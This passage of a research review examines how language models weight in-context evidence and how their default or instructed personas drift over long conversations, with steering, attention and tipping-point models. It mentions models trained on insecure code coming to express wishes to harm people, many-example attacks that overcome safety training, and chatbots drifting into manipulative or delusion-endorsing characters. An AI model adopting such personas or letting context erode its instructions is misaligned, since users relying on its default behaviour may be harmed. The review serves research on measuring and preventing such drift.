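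$$\alpha \leftarrow \rho\,\alpha + I(\text{heads}), \qquad \beta \leftarrow \rho\,\beta + I(\text{tails}),$$

where I is 1 if the latest flip had that result and 0 otherwise. With ρ = 1 this is ordinary updating. These are the values that fitted best:

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.91 |
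| Phi-2 | 0.88 | |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | |

The paper calls the discount "slight", which fits only the values near 0.9. At 0.88, a flip loses half its weight after about five and a half more flips. At 0.31, the latest flip soon has 69% of the total weight, so the rule nearly repeats the last result. Under this rule, the total weight of all past flips can never exceed 1/(1 − ρ), so a longer record does not make the estimate firmer. That limit is about 11 flips for the post-trained Mistral and fewer than two for the post-trained Llama.

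Gupta and colleagues suggest that post-training generally makes models quicker to switch. Two of the three model pairs support this, but the Mistral pair shows the opposite. The post-trained models also received the flips in a chat format with an added request, so their prompts differed as well as their training.

Another problem with fitting a constant ρ to a sequence that contains a switch is that the fitted value would also be below 1 for a learner that weighted all flips equally until it detected the switch and then discarded the first half.

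### Discounting the prior as well

The update rule multiplies the whole of α and β by ρ, including the imaginary flips that represent the prior. After n flips the prior's share of the prediction is therefore

$$\frac{s\,\rho^n}{s\,\rho^n + \dfrac{1-\rho^n}{1-\rho}}.$$

If each new coin flip multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by ρ = 0.9, a prior worth 10 imaginary flips is worth 10 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 3.49 flips after ten real ones. The real flips then have a combined weight of 6.51, so the prior's share of the total is about 35%. With ordinary updating, which doesn't discount older evidence, its share would be 50%.

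So far discounting has weakened the prior. But if only the flips lost weight and the prior kept all of its own, discounting would strengthen it:

| Flips so far | Prior's share, no discounting | Prior and flips discounted | Only flips discounted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 50% | 35% | 61% |
| 20 | 33% | 12% | 53% |
| 50 | 17% | 0.5% | 50% |

The last column may be the better analogy for a default persona, because a chatbot uses its trained parameters to compute every token, and they do not get older as the conversation grows. Gupta and colleagues compared only the first two rules, so their fits do not show whether the prior fades, which matters a great deal for very long conversations.

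The size of the prior is also uncertain. Li and colleagues estimated it from how far new coin flips shifted a model's answers when it had seen no earlier flips. When the models predicted the next flip, the prior equaled about 14 flips in Llama-3.1-8B and about 20 in Qwen3-8B, so a starting count of 10 is the right order of magnitude. When Llama was asked for the expected number of heads in a hundred tosses, its prior equaled 887 flips.

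### Dice and a moving average

*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) extended the method to two other tasks, again with 100 observations and a switch after the fiftieth. One task used a loaded die whose favoured face changed, and the other used numbers drawn from a bell curve whose average changed from 2 to −2. The paper tested the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B.

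Their filter also discounts the prior, in a slightly different way. Before each observation, it raises the current distribution to the power ρ, which flattens it. For a coin this would mean

$$\alpha - 1 \leftarrow \rho\,(\alpha - 1) + I(\text{heads}),$$

and likewise for β. The original bias fades as before, but one imaginary head and one imaginary tail always remain.

The best-fitting discount factor was below 1 for every model on both tasks. Zhang and colleagues plot the values without listing them, and describe them as lower in post-trained models and characteristic of each model family. The gap between a model's predictions and those of its best-fitting filter was typically less than 13% of the total error, and they conclude from this that the models update in a principled way. That percentage makes the fit look somewhat better than it is, because the rest of the error includes mistakes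 that any learner would make immediately after the switch, before it could know the new odds.

### Updates that are too small or too large

The coin experiments above presented the flips in one continuous list. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) presented them one per message, as evidence arrives in a conversation. Seven post-trained models of 3 to 70 billion parameters received 100 flips of a coin with a fixed bias of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and had to predict the next flip along the way.

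Nearly all the predictions moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. The smaller models tended to stay too close to 50%. The larger ones often overshot towards 0% or 100%, when a Bayesian learner would have stayed near the coin's true bias.

Forgetting cannot easily explain either error, because each request for a prediction included the running totals of heads and tails. The overconfidence may come partly from the task. The models had to answer A or B, and if a coin favours heads, the best way to be right as often as possible is to choose heads every time. A model trained to give the best single answer could therefore put nearly all its probability on heads even if it estimated a smaller bias in the coin.

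Splitting the same evidence into different numbers of messages also changed the error. In Qwen 3B, the smallest Qwen model tested, the average error was 26 percentage points with one flip per message, 15 with ten per message and 18 with all hundred in a single message. The effect was smaller in larger models.

In another of the benchmark's tasks, the models had to use up to 50 of a person's film ratings to work out which of four types of viewer the person was and to predict their rating of another film. Llama 70B was better than Llama 3B at recognising the type but worse at predicting the rating. Its average distance from the correct probabilities, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 45 for the type (against 61 for Llama 3B) and 53 for the rating (against 28).

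### Do models keep a count of the evidence?

A Bayesian learner needs to know how much evidence it has as well as what the evidence suggests. Starting from a uniform prior, one head in two flips and twenty heads in forty both give a prediction of 50%. One more head raises the first to 60% and the second only to 51%. Li and colleagues distinguish a belief's content, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations the belief is worth.

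To measure weight, they varied the share of heads in an old record and in m new flips. If a is the effect of the old share on the final answer and S is the effect of the new share, the weight is

$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}.$$

For a Bayesian learner, a = n/(s + n + m) and S = m/(s + n + m), so w equals n, the length of the old record.

In nine openly available models of 8 to 397 billion parameters, 64 earlier coin flips usually did not count as much as 64 new ones. A list of the 64 flips counted as much as 20 to 53 new flips, depending on the model and the question. A sentence giving the same totals counted as much as 9 to 151. The largest model was no closer to 64 than the smallest. For the largest model, the sentence counted as much as 9 new flips when the question was about the next hundred flips, and 25 when it was about the next one.

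The researchers ran a more direct test on six of the models. They chose lists and summaries of 64 flips that led a model to the same estimate, to within two percentage points, and then added the same 16 new flips to both. In four models, the new flips moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the list. In a fifth, they moved it 2.5 times as far after the list as after the summary. In the sixth, Qwen3-32B, they moved it about equally far in both cases.

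Li and colleagues propose that these models work out each answer from the visible text rather than keeping a running count of the evidence. They tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with a list of 64 flips, blocking everything after the list from attending to the first 48. The list's effect on the prediction fell to 34% of its original size, and its weight fell to 29%. The last 16 flips could still attend to the first 48, but any information they carried forward did not make up for the loss.

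Another test changed the model's internal activity directly, a technique called activation steering. The researchers took the average difference in activity between lists with 75% and 25% heads and added it to the model's activity at the end of another list. In two 8-billion-parameter models, this produced the intended prediction, but 16 new flips removed most or all of the effect, while an unrelated passage of the same length left it in place. In a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, the effect lasted at least as well as that of a real list. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B, adding the difference between long and short lists did not give a short list the weight of a long one.

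Written reasoning nearly removed the discounting of older evidence. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old and new totals and added them. In either form, 64 flips then had the weight of 58 to 67. The answers followed the written totals even when the model had miscounted.

The proposal may not apply to the most capable models. Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the list and the summary a weight of about 66, though its reasoning cannot be switched off. Gemini 4 Argon gave them 58 to 64 with reasoning switched off, and it reasoned anyway on only 5% of prompts. GPT-6 Sol gave the list about its full weight but the summary only 39 to 49. Researchers can see only these models' replies, so they cannot tell whether a model keeps a count or computes one quickly when asked.

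### What remains of the Bayesian description

The description still summarizes certain curves. Models begin with a bias, move towards the evidence and, in a running list, give recent items more influence. Li and colleagues repeated the main parts of Gupta and colleagues' design with three post-trained models, and in each the last 50 flips affected the prediction far more than the first 50.

The discount factor does not seem to be a fixed property of a model. Both teams tested the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B. At the fitted value of 0.47, adding 16 new flips would reduce the weight of everything before them to almost nothing. Yet when Li and colleagues put the new flips on a separate line, a list of 64 flips still counted as about 17. When the new flips were added to the end of the same line, they had no effect, which is the opposite of discounting old evidence. Qwen3.8-27B also conflicts with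 any constant discount factor, because doubling a list from 32 flips to 64 raised its weight from 8.6 to 21. If older flips count for less, doubling the list can at most double its weight.

This means we can't use an estimate of ρ from coin flips to predict how quickly a system prompt that sets a persona loses influence. A model that currently behaves the same way in two conversations may also respond very differently to the next ten messages in each.

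### The role of attention

Gupta and colleagues found little sign that models discount older evidence through attention. They placed a block of coin flips with one bias between flips with another and measured how much attention Llama-3.1-8B gave to each group. The amount of attention barely correlated with how close the model's estimate was to the Bayesian one (0.02 for one group and −0.03 for the other).

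Zhang and colleagues say in their introduction that the quality of updating is unrelated to the size of attention scores, but this contradicts their results section, where they report a correlation of −0.85 between attention to past rolls and the size of errors (more attention went with smaller errors). That figure comes from one model on one task. Both quantities could also change as the sequence gets longer, which would produce a correlation without any causal link.

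Li and colleagues' blocking experiment is better evidence because they intervened. A model clearly needs access to the old flips. But the amount of attention the flips receive is a poor guide to their influence, which also depends on what information the network takes from them and what later layers do with it. This is a reason to be cautious about explanations that infer a system prompt's influence from its share of attention.

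### Where the weighting comes from

The best-known explanation of why models use context this way comes from Xie and colleagues in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). Documents are usually coherent over long stretches, so a network predicts them better if it infers what kind of document it is processing. To test this, the researchers used a program that draws a hidden "concept" and then generates a whole document from it (*Position*, 2024). Transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, trained on this artificial text learned to infer the concept shared by a few examples in a prompt, even though the prompts did not look like the training documents. The researchers also proved that this can happen in a simplified setting. They acknowledge in a post for the Stanford AI Lab that it is a hypothesis that ordinary text has the same effect.

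Their explanation accounts for the use of context but not for discounting. Each artificial document has one concept throughout, so an ideal learner should weight old and new evidence equally. Real documents change topic and speaker, which would reward a preference for recent text, but the rate at which models discount older evidence does not match very well. Clarkson and Robinson's best decaying cache halved a word's weight after 139 words. A flip in Gupta and colleagues' prompts takes about three words, so even the slowest forgetting in their table halves the weight of a flip after only 22 words. Perhaps lists of flips resemble text where the last few items matter most, or perhaps the models are partly copying recent patterns.

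Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied how training determines what a model does with its context. In one experiment they trained transformers on sequences of coloured balls drawn from a fixed collection of urns. A network can learn to predict the next colour by memorising the urns and working out which one is in use, or by counting the colours so far and adding a small starting count to each, as a Bayesian learner does when estimating how often a coin lands heads. The second method also works for urns that were not in training.

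The networks memorised the urns when there were few of them and counted when there were many. With an intermediate number, they counted at first and switched to memorising after more training. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Memorising predicts the training sequences better but becomes more complex as the number of urns grows. They found the same two phases in a regression task and a classification task.

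These results show that the balance between context and prior can depend on the variety and amount of training, but not that training produces discounting, because each sequence came from a single urn. The differences between base and post-trained models in Gupta and colleagues' table are more relevant because each pair has the same architecture, but the prompts also differed. A direct test would be to train identical networks on sequences that switch between urns at different rates, and check whether the fitted discount factor varies with the switching rate.

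## Personas as hypotheses that context makes more or less likely

The text of a conversation is evidence about what sort of character is speaking, just as coin flips are evidence about a coin's bias. On this view, a model treats the possible characters as rival hypotheses, like a reader working out whether Ann or Ben wrote a letter, and each exchange makes some characters more probable and others less.

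Marks and colleagues apply the idea to training by asking what sort of character would give each reply in the training data. Models trained to put security holes into the code they write for simple tasks have gone on to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues argue that this happens because somebody who sabotages code is unlikely to be a conscientious assistant in other respects. The wider change does not appear if the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, since writing it then shows only obedience. By analogy, a cruel remark should be strong evidence about who is speaking in the rest of a conversation if nobody requested it, but weak evidence if it is part of a villain's speech that the user requested.

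Some evidence suggests that ordinary text in the context has this effect too. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) cites a test that measured a model's surprise, which is high when the model gives the next token a low probability, on text generated in the voice of a role. Surprise was low from the start when the prompt set the matching role, but with an ordinary prompt it began high and fell towards the same level as the text went on. The paper interprets this fall as a shift in belief from the Assistant to the role, and calls the interpretation speculative. A cache model's surprise would also fall, because it would give a higher probability to words the role had already used, without inferring anything about a speaker.

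### Prior odds, evidence and steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a formula and fitted it to language models in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They consider two hypotheses: a target persona c, such as a psychopath, and its complement c′, which covers every other way of behaving, including the default persona. As with the two letter-writers, the log odds of c are the prior log odds, which they call b, plus the evidence from the context. b is negative when the model starts out favouring the default.

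In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, the context is a list of N questions, each with the answer that the target persona would give. Earlier research on long lists of examples, including attacks that use many examples to overcome safety training, found that each further example improved a model's predictions by less. Bigelow and colleagues therefore model the evidence as γN^(1−α), rather than as proportional to N, which would treat every answer as an equally strong and independent clue. The constant γ is the contribution of the first example, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the returns diminish. The nth example adds roughly (1−α)γn^(−α) to the log odds.

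They also used activation steering. They took the average difference in activity between persona-matching answers and the opposite answers, and added m times this difference at one layer. If a network represents a persona as a direction in its activity, as many researchers assume, a step of fixed length along that direction should change the log odds by a fixed amount, a·m, whatever the context contains. For a context x, adding the three parts gives

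$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The probability of the persona is 1/(1 + e^(−L)), where L is this sum. (One intermediate equation in the paper has its signs reversed, which would make the persona less probable as examples accumulate. The version here agrees with the paper's definitions and its final model.)

The crossover point N* is where the two hypotheses are equally probable, so the sum is zero:

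$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change of prior because its effect does not depend on the context. That description is reasonable, but a fixed amount of extra evidence would change the log odds in the same way, so we cannot tell from the model's answers which occurred.

### How long a strong default lasts

Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of a model's default persona over some other character, and the first turn of a conversation doubles the other character's odds. If evidence adds fully (α = 0), every later turn doubles them again. Seven doublings multiply the odds by 128, so the other character becomes more likely than the default at turn 7.

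With α = 0.5, N turns multiply the odds by 2 to the power √N. The odds double for the second time at turn 4 and for the third time at turn 9. The crossover comes at turn 44, when one more turn raises the odds by only about 5%. If the prior is ten times stronger, at 990 to 1, the crossover moves to turn 100.

| Turns | Probability of the other character, α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.5, prior ten times stronger |
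| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 56% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 16 | 99.8% | 14% | 1.6% |
| 44 | over 99.9% | 50% | 9% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 91% | 51% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

A stronger prior therefore delays the change without preventing it. The delay is much longer when returns diminish. If α is zero, the same tenfold increase moves the crossover only from turn 7 to turn 10. Steering has an equivalent effect. An a·m of about −2.3 makes the prior ten times stronger, and one of +2.3 brings the crossover forward from turn 44 to turn 11.

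The claim that no finite prior is enough depends on the power law, under which evidence grows without limit. If older evidence is instead discounted by a constant factor, the total evidence has a ceiling. In this example, the crossover would never come if the discount factor were below about 0.85 and the prior kept its full weight.

The paper describes the change as sudden, which is only partly true of the example. The probability rises from 10% to 90% between turns 4 and 10 when α is zero, but between turns 12 and 97 when α is 0.5. The slower rise looks abrupt when context length is plotted on a logarithmic scale, but a user would experience it as gradual.

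### The fit to three small models

Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 questions. Three describe what psychologists call the dark triad: psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). The other two describe moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asks whether the model would make a certain statement, and the persona's answer is "Yes" for half of the questions and "No" for the rest.

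The main experiments used post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each combination of 25 context lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, and 29 steering strengths, the researchers averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random lists. They then fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and α to the resulting 725 averages for each model and question set.

The formula's predictions matched the models' behaviour very closely. On data held out of the fit, the correlation was 0.98 for Llama, 0.98 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. For the crossover points, it was 0.97, 0.91 and 0.97 respectively. The formula also did well outside the original question sets, with a correlation of 0.96 on a task where the model had to learn to swap the labels for good and bad financial news. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the model already tended to claim, such as an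 interest in science.

These correlations show less about long contexts than they may seem to. The researchers held out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time, but fitted the formula to data from every context length. The test therefore measured how well the formula could fill in a missing steering strength from those on either side, not whether it could predict behaviour at 128 examples from behaviour at 16. That prediction would be more useful to someone worried about a conversation that is still growing.

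Averaging also hides how the model behaves on individual lists. If the model switched abruptly in each list but at a different point every time, the average would still rise smoothly. Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits averages better than raw data. It could therefore describe many conversations well on average but predict a single conversation poorly.

Steering typically worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in one other model, Phi-4-mini. When steering was too strong in either direction, the answers approached an even split between "Yes" and "No", even with very long contexts. A fixed shift in the log odds cannot produce that result, so the formula holds only for moderate steering.

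Llama-3.1-70B moved away from its default sooner than the smaller models, beginning to match the personas after just a few examples. The formula still fitted it with a correlation of 0.98. Perhaps larger models are better at working out what a list of answers has in common. But only one larger model was tested, and none of the models tested is close to the strongest models of 2026.

### From question lists to conversations

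The experiments differ from ordinary conversation in ways that matter for drift. The model chose between "Yes" and "No", and the researchers took the probability of the persona's answer as the probability of the persona. In ordinary conversation, a persona shows in tone, advice, length and much else, and there are many possible personas. A model might move from a careful assistant to a warmer one and then to a devoted believer, and two hypotheses are too few to represent that sequence.

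More importantly, the researchers had written all the answers in the list, and every one agreed with the persona. In a conversation, a chatbot writes its own side, and its early replies usually come from the default persona. Under the formula, those replies are evidence for the default. The paper's derivation allows for mixed evidence by subtracting the number of answers that fit one hypothesis from the number that fit the other. Suppose that in the example above, with α at 0.5 and a prior of 99 to 1, only 60% of turns fit the other character and 40% fit the default. The crossover then moves from turn 44 to turn 1,099, and with an even split it would never happen.

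Nobody has tested that part of the derivation with the persona lists, but it suggests that drift depends heavily on the mix of text in a conversation. It also suggests that each time a chatbot answers a provocation in its default character, the reply adds evidence for that character. Once the model's replies begin to fit the new character, they add to the evidence against the default.

Another difficulty is that researchers can't calculate what an ideal learner would predict about a persona, as they can for a coin. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) points out that this is because nobody knows a pretrained model's prior over personas. Bigelow and colleagues estimated b from the same answers that the formula is meant to explain. Their results show that the models behave as if they were updating a belief about a persona, but cannot show that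 the updating is correct or that the models represent anything like a belief.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* proposes measuring belief from the model's internal activity instead. It gives a model a list of first-person statements by one persona, asks for another statement, and tracks how far the activity has moved towards a direction associated with that persona. The list still contains only one persona, but the model replies in free text.

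A formula for real dialogue would also need to distinguish who wrote the evidence. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) does this with a statistical model that estimates the probability that the next message endorses a delusion. The model combines four influences: the chatbot's earlier messages on the person, the person's on the chatbot, and each one's earlier messages on their own later ones. Each influence fades at its own rate. Like the formula for personas, the model adds up influences and converts the total into a probability with an S-shaped curve, but it can also represent a user and a chatbot pushing each other in the same direction.

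### Inferring a character or copying answers

A model could also match a persona by copying earlier text. Many transformers contain induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. Copying might cause narrower drift than inferring a character. A model that infers a gullible character from a conversation about mathematics might become gullible about medicine too, while one that only copies would repeat its earlier praise when the mathematics came up again but might still give sound medical advice.

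The persona experiments rule out the simplest form of copying. Half of the persona's answers are "Yes" and half are "No", so a model that repeated the most common answer would be right only half the time. But a model could still copy the answer to the earlier statement most similar in meaning, much as a neural cache finds similar past situations. This could work well with dozens of examples about the same trait.

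Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, looked for both mechanisms in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it sequences of words generated by a random walk on a hidden map, where each step moves to a neighbouring word. One map was a ring of 16 words and the other was a four-by-four grid. The model had to predict a valid neighbour of the current word. In some tests they alternated stretches from the two maps in varying proportions.

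Kowalyshyn and colleagues fitted nearly the same curve as Bigelow and colleagues, with a separate prior for each map. The grid had the lower prior, and its crossover came later as the share of ring text rose. Their claim that copying cannot explain these results seems too strong. The grid has 24 connections and the ring has 16, so a model that only copied would also need more text before all of the grid's connections appeared, and more still if ring text took up part of the space.

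The internal evidence is also mixed. With equal amounts of both kinds of text, the researchers could recover both maps from the model's activity, in separate sets of directions, whereas they expected copying to produce a single blend. However, their measure of how closely the activity follows a map, where lower is better, rose from 0.785 with a short context to 0.828 with a long one. The change is within the stated uncertainty of 0.076, but it does not support the claim that the match improved.

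They then copied late-layer activity from a run on one map into a run on the other. This transferred the first map's predictions almost completely, and even made the model favour connections that never appeared in the second text. But the first text was 1,400 tokens long and had probably included those connections many times, so the transferred activity may have carried information copied from that text.

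Their steering test is harder to explain by copying. Steering along a single direction, the average difference in activity between the two maps, recovered about 45% of the difference in predictions between them. Random directions and directions from shuffled labels had almost no effect. The correct neighbours differ from word to word, so a direction that helps across many words suggests that the model has some general information about which map is in use. The direction was much less effective at raising the probability of particular connections missing from the text.

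Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that inference and copying operate together. This is plausible for personas too, though word maps are very different from characters. A more direct test would fill the context with examples of one trait, such as flattery about business plans, and then measure other traits, such as honesty about medical risks. Copying should have little effect on the other traits, while inference should change those that tend to go with flattery in people.

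### Competition for attention

Another explanation of sudden changes doesn't use hypotheses about characters. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) derives a tipping point from the arithmetic of a single attention head.

In the simplified attention head, every word is a vector, and a word gets more attention the larger its dot product with the latest word. The dot product is large when two vectors are long and point in similar directions. The head averages the vectors of the words so far, weighted by attention, and the next word is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with that average.

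Let G stand for good output, such as a correct statement, and B for bad output. Suppose the prompt favours G at first. Every G that the head produces pulls the average closer to G. Usually this would make another G more likely. But if G has a larger dot product with B than with itself, which can happen when B's vector is longer, each new G also moves the balance towards B. After enough of them, B wins. In words, the formula is

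$$n^* = \frac{\text{the prompt's lean towards good output}}{\text{the push towards bad output from each new good word}} - \text{good words already in the prompt}.$$

If a single vector P represents the neutral part of the prompt and g is the number of good words in it, then approximately

$$n^* \approx \frac{P\cdot(G-B)}{G\cdot(B-G)}\,e^{(P-G)\cdot G} - g.$$

The exponential adjusts for how much attention a prompt word gets compared with a generated one. Suppose it equals 1, the prompt contains no good words and favours good output by 0.45, and each good word pushes towards bad output by 0.1. Then n* is 4.5, so the output turns bad after five good words.

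This head has no learned rules for comparing words and ignores their order, and no further layers process its output. Huo and Johnson (2026) describe the one-head version as a massive over-simplification in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*. When they extend the model to many layers, they find that extra layers preserve more of the prompt and so delay the switch. To get an explicit formula, they still assume one head per layer and leave out most of what training changes.

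Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, tested a version of the formula on six models of 124 to 410 million parameters. They asked each model whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people, for 18 combinations of model and prompt. They located good and bad output by averaging the model's internal activity over six phrases of each kind. They then tested the formula's predictions of whether bad output would come immediately or after a delay.

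The formula was right in 16 of the 18 cases, but a rule that always predicted immediate bad output would have been right in 13. As a separate check, the researchers had another language model classify each generated sentence as bad or not. Its classifications matched the measure based on internal activity in all but two cases. Both mismatches involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat", which shares most of its words with the false statement. The sentence check also counted off-topic and repetitive sentences as bad output. Models of this size produce such sentences constantly, so they don't necessarily show that the model has taken on another character.

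Huo and Johnson later tested seven models of up to 12 billion parameters and correctly predicted 19 of 21 cases. They again checked whether the switch was immediate or delayed, but not the exact value of n*. None of the models had been through the post-training that creates a default assistant persona, so the tests cannot show how a model shifts away from that persona.

In the belief model, a reply in the default persona is evidence for that persona and makes a change less likely. But in the attention formula, each good output brings the switch closer once the conditions for a delayed switch are met. Researchers could test these predictions by inserting extra replies in the default persona into a conversation and measuring whether the change comes later or sooner.

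The belief model also ignores the order of the text, since it counts only how many examples the context contains. In October 2026, Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* reported on a further study by Johnson and Huo, published in *Patterns*, which shows that changing the order of certain prompts can drastically change a chatbot's answers. If order matters as much for personas, a formula that depends on N alone is incomplete.

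The largest comparison with real conversations is in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), which analysed 207,443 chatbot messages from the conversations of 19 people who had come to harm. The share of undesirable content so far was the best predictor of whether the next message would be undesirable, with an odds ratio of 4.7 (a ratio of 1 means no relationship). The ratio was 2.7 when the user's message immediately before was undesirable, and 1.04 for the length of the conversation, which predicted almost nothing on its own.

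Johnson and Huo count this as support for their account, but it fits the belief model at least as well, because in that model the content of the text matters and its length matters only through the evidence it adds. It is also consistent with copying. The data are observational, and some users may have pursued a delusion throughout the conversation. Earlier undesirable content would then be a good predictor even if it had no influence on the chatbot's later replies.

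## How instructed personas fade

In the persona inference experiments, researchers filled the context with text that favoured one character. An instructed persona can weaken without such text, even when the user asks only ordinary questions.

### Two chatbots with different instructions

Much of the later research refers back to an experiment in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the Li and colleagues of the coin-flip experiments). In the experiment, two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, an openly available model from Meta, talked to each other, each with its own system prompt. One copy played the user and opened with a randomly chosen line, such as a question about celebrity culture. The other was the agent being tested. Each conversation ran for eight rounds, with one message from each side per round.

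To test the agent at a given round, the researchers replaced the user's message at that point in the transcript with a fixed probe question and had the agent answer it. The probe never became part of the conversation, so repeated testing could not remind the agent of its role. For an agent told always to reply in French, the probe was "What do you do in London as a tourist?" and the score was the probability that the answer was in French, according to a language-detection program. For one told to be very happy, the probe asked about its most disappointing experience, and a program rated how positive the answer sounded. The benchmark has 100 system prompts, each with a short program that gives a score between 0 and 1, so no person or language model has to judge the answers.

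The researchers averaged the scores over 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts and found that the agent gradually stopped following its own instruction. They also asked the agent the partner's probe question and scored the answer against the partner's instruction. The agent gradually adopted that instruction, although it had never seen the partner's system prompt, only the messages the partner wrote under it. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, followed its own instructions better in the same test, but its score still fell by 10%.

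Some of this adoption has ordinary explanations. Replying in French to a partner who keeps writing in French is common courtesy, and a model could copy its partner's phrasing without inferring anything about a character. Only one of the benchmark's five categories concerns the agent's character. The others cover languages, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and memorised facts. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), called the effect persona drift. The final version calls it instruction drift, which fits the tests better because a model that lapses from French into English may be the same character in every other respect.

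### Attention to the system prompt

Li and colleagues suspected that the system prompt was losing its share of attention. They measured this share as

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{|s|} \alpha_{t,i},$$

where α_{t,i} is the attention weight on token i when the model has read t tokens, and the sum runs over the |s| tokens of the system prompt.

If attention were spread evenly over all earlier text, π(t) would be |s|/t. A 50-token system prompt would get 10% of the attention at token 500 and 7% at token 700, so its share would shrink noticeably during a 200-token reply. The measured share stayed roughly level during each reply and dropped sharply between replies, after a message from the partner arrived. Simple dilution does not predict the level stretches, so something about the partner's text besides its length seems to matter.

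The plot behind this finding shows 12 conversations and a single attention head, one of about a thousand in LLaMA2-7B, a model a tenth the size of the one whose drift the researchers had measured. They also compared LLaMA2-7B before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of post-training that rewards replies people prefer. After RLHF, the model gave the system prompt more attention, though the share still declined. The researchers conclude that RLHF helps against drift, but they measured only attention in this comparison.

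### The cone argument

Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the pattern. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow from a common starting point. Earlier research found that these arrows tend to lie within a narrow cone. Attention adds arrows with positive weights, and any such sum of arrows from one cone stays inside it. So if the system prompt's arrows lie in a narrow cone, and the network's other operations don't push them out, everything the agent writes by itself will stay in or near that cone.

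The user's messages can point in any direction, so as they arrive, the smallest cone that contains the whole conversation gets wider and the system prompt's cone becomes a smaller part of it. On this account, the agent's own text produces the level stretches and the user's text produces the drops.

If the system prompt's arrows span d₁ dimensions and the whole conversation's span d₂, the system prompt's share of the wider cone is at most of the order of ε^(d₂−d₁), where ε measures how far an arrow may stray from its cone. With ε at 0.1, three new dimensions shrink that share by a factor of about a thousand. The paper also proves that random user tokens will almost certainly widen the cone to the whole space once there are slightly more than four times as many tokens as dimensions. This result is less relevant in practice because the 70B model has 8,192 dimensions and would need about 33,000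 tokens, eight times what its context window can hold.

The argument leaves out much of the network. More seriously, it concerns the directions of the arrows, while the measurements concern attention. Attention weights sum to one, so text that stays inside the system prompt's cone can still draw attention away from the system prompt. The system prompt's share could therefore fall during the agent's own replies too, which means the level stretches do not follow from the theorem. Li and colleagues present the argument as idealised and acknowledge that it does not track how tokens are distributed within the cones.

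They also say that their measurements show "merely the co-occurrence" of drift and falling attention. Split-softmax, their method for artificially raising attention to the system prompt, made agents follow the prompt better. This shows that attention can affect how well agents follow the prompt, but the original drift could still have had another cause. Gupta and colleagues' coin-flip result on attention is a reason to doubt that falling attention caused the drift, although it may not apply to a system prompt, which is a standing instruction rather than one observation among many.

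*Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites a somewhat different account, in which transformers lack executive control, the ability to focus harder on a task as distractions accumulate. An instructed persona would then fade because nothing in the network compensates for the growing amount of competing text.

### Reversion to the default

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, followed roles for more than 100 rounds. They point out that when two models talk to each other, an experimenter cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of the partner. So they fixed the user's messages in advance and sent every model the same ones, regardless of its replies. One set was an interview about the character's life and opinions. The other was requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon.

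Seven models, from small open ones with 4 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. Each model also went through the dialogues with no assigned role, to show its default behavior for comparison. The researchers cut every dialogue at ten points and added test questions after each cut. The questions covered the character's personality and background, general tasks, and harmful and harmless requests. Another language model scored most of the answers.

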